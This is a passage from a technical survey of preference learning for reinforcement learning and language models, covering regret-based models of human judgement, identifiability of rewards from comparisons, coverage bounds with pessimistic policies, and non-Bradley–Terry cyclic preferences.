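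Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, using synthetic answers from the regret model. They compared agents that used the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent did better in 73 of them. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode brought the highest advantage in each state closer to zero but didn't remove the bias completely.

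They also apply the idea to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, as if later turns didn't count. If the score is a reward, this method ignores the rest of the conversation. If it is an optimal advantage, it already includes the consequences of the reply, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The code is the same in both cases, so the success of chatbot training can't show which interpretation is right.

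### Changing how people judge

An engineer who can't find a preference model that fits how people judge clips might instead guide people to judge them as a chosen model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery game and compared each guided group with people who had no such guidance. The table shows whether the answers moved closer to the intended model.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
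|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's score | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the model, then test in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the model, then test in a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

Showing people the scores requires knowing the true reward, so it only proves that people can be influenced. Teaching is more practical, but learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game may have tired people out. Those trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people's preferences already fit the regret model better than trained people's preferences fit partial return.

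Closer agreement did not always produce a better reward function. When people learned to judge by partial return and stayed in the same game, the resulting policies were comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return, which remain even when people answer accurately.

In the last intervention, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage subjects to judge by partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making". Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only the events in the clip, which resembles the partial-return question. Their raters may therefore have judged more by partial return than the delivery subjects did.

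Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also added tunnels that moved the van to a random exit, so that good decisions could have bad results. They asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping they would judge outcomes, including the value of the final position. The answers instead moved significantly towards regret, which suggests that small changes in wording can affect judgements in ways the designer did not intend.

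### Which future the viewer has in mind

Optimal advantage assumes that the agent acts optimally after each action. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object that this treats every clip as if an optimal policy had produced it. They define the regret of an action as V\*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where π is the policy that produced the clip and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return after taking a in s and then following π.

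The difference can be large. Suppose the agent in the plain grid moves up from the starting corner. By the first definition, this move has a regret of 0. But if the agent moves at random, it will need 25 more steps on average from the next cell, so Q^π is −26 and the regret is −4 + 26 = 22. The same move can therefore have a regret of 0 or 22, depending on the agent's policy. Cho and colleagues argue that a learner that doesn't know the policy can mistake the results of a bad policy for bad luck in the environment.

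They tested the idea on six simulated robot-arm tasks against contrastive preference learning, an earlier method that fits a policy directly to comparisons using optimal advantage. On data from a mixture of policies, their method had the higher success rate in all 12 combinations of task and data set. When the task was picking an object from a bin and each clip was compared only once, their method succeeded 84% of the time and contrastive preference learning 18%. Their method also did better than one that first learns a reward function in 7 of the 12 combinations. A trained program compared the clips by estimating regret, so the results support the algorithm but don't show that people judge this way.

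Kim, Cho and colleagues extend this definition to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). Their method, RePO, scores each reasoning step partly by how far the policy that wrote the text is likely to depart from optimal behaviour later. Drawing on psychology, they argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will end and what else the writer could have done.

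On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, RePO won 36.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after correction for length. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward function, won 23.9%. KTO, which learns from replies marked good or bad and doesn't use regret, won 34.7%, and it beat RePO by 30.4% to 27.1% on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The gain over DPO therefore may not come from regret. The training comparisons were synthetic or based on whether a mathematics answer was correct, so these results don't test human judgement either.

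Because a viewer may not know what optimal play looks like, *SP3O* scores a clip by its discounted reward plus the viewer's rough estimate of what the same agent will earn afterwards. To make this estimate, the viewer only has to extrapolate the behaviour on the screen. Errors in the estimate matter less for longer clips because the discount shrinks them more. The experiments used simulated answers, with the actual later rewards in place of the viewer's estimate.

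Unlike regret, this score doesn't subtract the value of the starting position. Suppose one clip shows the agent next to the goal, pushing against the wall twice, and another shows it moving from the far corner to the centre. If we ignore the discount and the viewer expects the agent to head straight for the goal afterwards, the clips score −3 and −4, so 73% of people should pick the agent pushing against the wall. Their regrets are 2 and 0, so under the regret model 88% should pick the agent that moved to the centre. Asking people to compare such clips would directly test the two models against each other.

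## What a finite set of comparisons can support

In real data sets, people judge most pairs only once, and a single answer shows which item a person prefers but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) points out that a program with only such answers must infer the strength of a preference by generalising from other comparisons. The choice of pairs therefore matters as well as the number.

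### Terms that depend only on the prompt

Language models are a simple case, because people usually compare two replies to the same prompt. Suppose two replies to a prompt have rewards of 7 and 5. Subtracting 6 from both, while leaving the rewards for other prompts unchanged, gives 1 and −1. The gap is still 2, so people still pick the reply with the higher reward 88% of the time. Adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves every choice probability unchanged.

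*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) proves that reward functions related in this way also have the same optimal policy, even when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model. For a given prompt, the extra term adds the same amount to every reply's reward. DPO settles the ambiguity by convention rather than removing it. It scores a reply by a constant times log(p / q), where p and q are the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference model give the reply. Only one of the equivalent reward functions has this form, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. Later variants, such as the multi-objective method in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), start from the same equivalence.

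The extra term matters when someone compares scores across prompts. A developer who discards every reply with a score below 2 would keep both replies to the second prompt before the subtraction and neither afterwards. In a conversation, the first reply influences what the user writes next, so a term that depends on the user's second message can also change which first reply leads to the highest total.

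### Which directions the comparisons cover

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse finite data under the assumption that the reward is linear:

r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a).

Here s is the prompt, a is the reply, φ(s, a) is a known list of d numbers (the features) that describes the reply, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. For a language model, the features usually come from the trained network with its last layer removed.

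The choice between two replies depends only on the difference between their features, x = φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀), because the reward gap is θ · x. Zhu and colleagues collect the differences from n comparisons in a matrix,

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / n.

For any change v to the weights, vᵀΣv is the average of (v · xᵢ)², the squared change in the reward gap of each compared pair. If this average is zero, the weights θ and θ + v fit the answers equally well. These changes form the *null space* of Σ. Repeating the same comparisons, however often, cannot determine the weights along these directions.

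The simplest features give each reply its own entry, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere ("one-hot" features), so θ is a list of rewards. The null space then always includes changes that add the same constant to every reward, and it includes only those changes if the comparisons link all the replies, directly or through a chain. If people compare only A with B and C with D, each pair has its own undetermined constant, and collecting more answers to those two comparisons can't determine whether A is better than C.

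Zhu and colleagues require the entries of θ to sum to zero so that θ is identifiable. With one-hot features this is a normalisation, because subtracting the average reward from every reply's reward satisfies the condition without changing the differences between rewards. With general features, however, the condition restricts which preferences the model can represent. If the two features are accuracy and clarity, for example, one weight must be the negative of the other, so the model can't represent people who value both.

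In one example, a single prompt has two replies, A with features (1, 1) and B with features (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so comparisons depend only on the second weight. If people pick A 73.1% of the time, that weight is 1 under the Bradley–Terry model. The first weight, t, could be anything, but this is harmless because A is worth t + 1 and B is worth t, so A is worth 1 more than B whatever t is.

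Another reply, C, has features (0, 1) and a reward of 1 for every t. If t is 2, the rewards of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, so C is the worst. If t is −1, they are 0, −1 and 1, so C is the best. The sum-to-zero condition sets t to −1 and therefore ranks C first, although nobody has compared C with any other reply.

### How quickly the fitted reward improves

Let u be the error in the weights that maximise the likelihood of the answers. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues bounds it with probability at least 1 − δ:

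√(uᵀ(Σ + λI)u) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (κ²n) + λB²).

C is a fixed constant, B is the maximum allowed length of θ, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes Σ + λI invertible. Apart from the λ terms, the left side is the typical error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. The bound on this error shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The lemma barely constrains weights in the null space beyond the length limit already assumed.

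The constant κ (γ in the paper) is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap the assumptions allow. If that gap is G,

κ = 1 / (2 + exp(−G) + exp(G)).

With features of length at most L, G is 2LB. The printed lemma has LB, but its proof uses 2LB. A largest gap of 2 gives a κ of about 0.105, and a gap of 4 gives about 0.018. Since the bound depends on κ²n, the same guarantee needs about 35 times as many comparisons when the largest gap rises from 2 to 4. When the gap is large, reversals are too rare to reveal its size, as with the wins of 9 and 11 in the gamble. The bound describes the worst case, and estimates can be more accurate than it guarantees when most pairs have small gaps.

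### Why a policy can fail despite a good fit

A small error on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the policy may choose an action the comparisons barely cover. Zhu and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.9 with four actions and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
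| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

People compare actions 1 and 2 a total of n − 1 times, which determines the second weight well. They compare actions 2 and 3 only once, so the first weight depends on a single answer. About 27% of the time, the person picks action 2, the worse action. When that happens, the fitted first weight is usually positive, and action 1 or 2 appears best. A greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest fitted reward, then earns at least 1 less reward than action 4 would.

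The proof multiplies the probability of the misleading answer (at least 0.26), the probability that the other comparisons are close enough to their expected split (0.5), and the loss (1). The average loss is therefore at least 0.13, which exceeds the theorem's figure of 0.1. The theorem covers every n above 1, but the written proof requires n above 500. The greedy policy also failed in simulations by Zhu and colleagues, which used 10 to 500 comparisons and were repeated 100 times at each size.

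The pair needed to estimate the first weight is compared only once, however large n becomes, so a large data set can still have too few comparisons of a particular pair. The theorem therefore doesn't show that maximum likelihood fails when every pair keeps a fixed share of a growing data set. In that case, the estimate of the first weight would become accurate too.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is *pessimism*. Their algorithm takes all the weights that are consistent with the data according to Lemma 3.1, scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the example, action 3 has reward 0 under any weights. The true weights are very likely among those considered, so the pessimistic scores of actions 1 and 2 are at most −0.9 and −1, and the algorithm chooses action 3 or 4. It loses at most 0.1, and loses nothing once the data clearly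 show that the second weight is positive. The theorem bounds its loss by a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

Theorem 3.2 gives the general guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most

C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (κ²n) + λB²) × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ\* − v)‖,

where φ\* is the optimal policy's average features and v is a reference vector that the engineer chooses. The second factor measures coverage. It is large when φ\* − v points in a direction that the comparisons barely cover. Subtracting v from all the features doesn't change which policy is best, but it can improve the bound greatly. For replies A and B above, with λ = 0.01 and A as the better reply, the second factor is about 10 if v is zero and about 1 if v is B's features. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

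The comparisons need to cover only the optimal policy well, because pessimism already keeps the algorithm from overrating the others. If they don't cover the optimal policy, the theorem holds with any other policy in its place, so the algorithm does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. It can still miss a better option. For example, without the sum-to-zero condition, it would choose A over the uncompared reply C, even if C were the best.

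Exact pessimism is hard to compute for a neural network. A common substitute is to penalise a language model for moving away from the model it started as, which keeps its replies similar to those that people compared. Zhu and colleagues present their analysis as a reason for this penalty. But their error bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that doesn't vanish as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

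### Whole runs and changing behaviour

The analysis extends to comparisons of two runs from the same starting state. Here x is the difference between the runs' summed features, and the starting state plays the role of the prompt, so a term that depends only on that state cancels. Longer runs allow larger reward gaps, which can make κ exponentially smaller. The pessimistic algorithm also requires the environment's transition probabilities to calculate which features each policy would collect.

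Zhu and colleagues also consider people who compare two actions in the same state by the value of taking each one and then playing optimally. This ranks the actions in the same order as regret would. Good coverage again leads to a good policy. With poor coverage, they don't know how to apply pessimism, because the data give bounds on the values of optimal play, but the algorithm needs bounds for every policy.

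Christiano and colleagues didn't assume they could reset the environment to a chosen state, so they couldn't rely on a shared start. To test how much it helps to keep collecting comparisons throughout training, they also fitted the reward network only to comparisons from the beginning. On the Atari games, this version used about 5,000 comparisons labeled by a program with access to the true reward, while the standard version used 5,500 spread over training.

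The early answers reflected only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Since the two versions had almost the same number of answers, the timing of the comparisons probably caused this. An untrained agent rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won. In the standard version, only 500 of the comparisons came from an untrained agent, and the network trained on the latest 3,000 answers so that new behaviour had enough weight.

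Language-model data can have similar gaps. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure coverage by *connectivity*. For any two reward functions, they take the average squared difference between their reward gaps on the training pairs and divide it by the same average on the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio for any two reward functions. If it is low, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs.

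Linear reward functions were trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets, and all were tested on pairs from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of replies to instructions. The margin is the average size of the learned reward gaps.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
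| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two data sets that emphasise safety despite its smaller margin, as one would expect if coverage matters. But the comparison covers only four data sets, and another reward model supplied the test answers. The connectivity estimates are also rough. Connectivity is 1 by definition when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet the estimate for UltraFeedback on its own test set is about 0.0009.

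### When choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

All these guarantees assume that some set of scores explains the choices. People who judge by regret still satisfy this assumption, although their scores are not partial returns. Cyclic preferences violate the assumption. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, no scores can reproduce all three preferences.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted model is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. The fitted model therefore depends on which pairs people compare, even with unlimited data.

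In the cyclic example, A, B and C get the same score if people compare all three pairs equally often. If people compare C with A half as often as each of the other pairs, A gets the highest score. If they compare C with A twice as often, C gets the highest and A the lowest. If they never compare C with A, the model predicts that 84% of people prefer A to C, when the true figure is 30%.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations with 16 items. They added cycles to choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model, without changing the closest Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the same target with and without the cycles. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without cycles, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points with them.

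Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right if, for each prompt, one source supplies the preferred reply and another independently supplies the rejected one. The fitted score of a reply is then the log of the ratio between the first source's probability of producing it and the second's, plus a constant for each prompt. If a strong model writes all the preferred replies and a weak one all the rejected replies, the score measures how typical a reply is of the strong model relative to the weak one, which may differ from how much people like it. The two replies are not independent if someone makes the preferred one by editing the rejected one, and Pukdee and colleagues treat such data as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.
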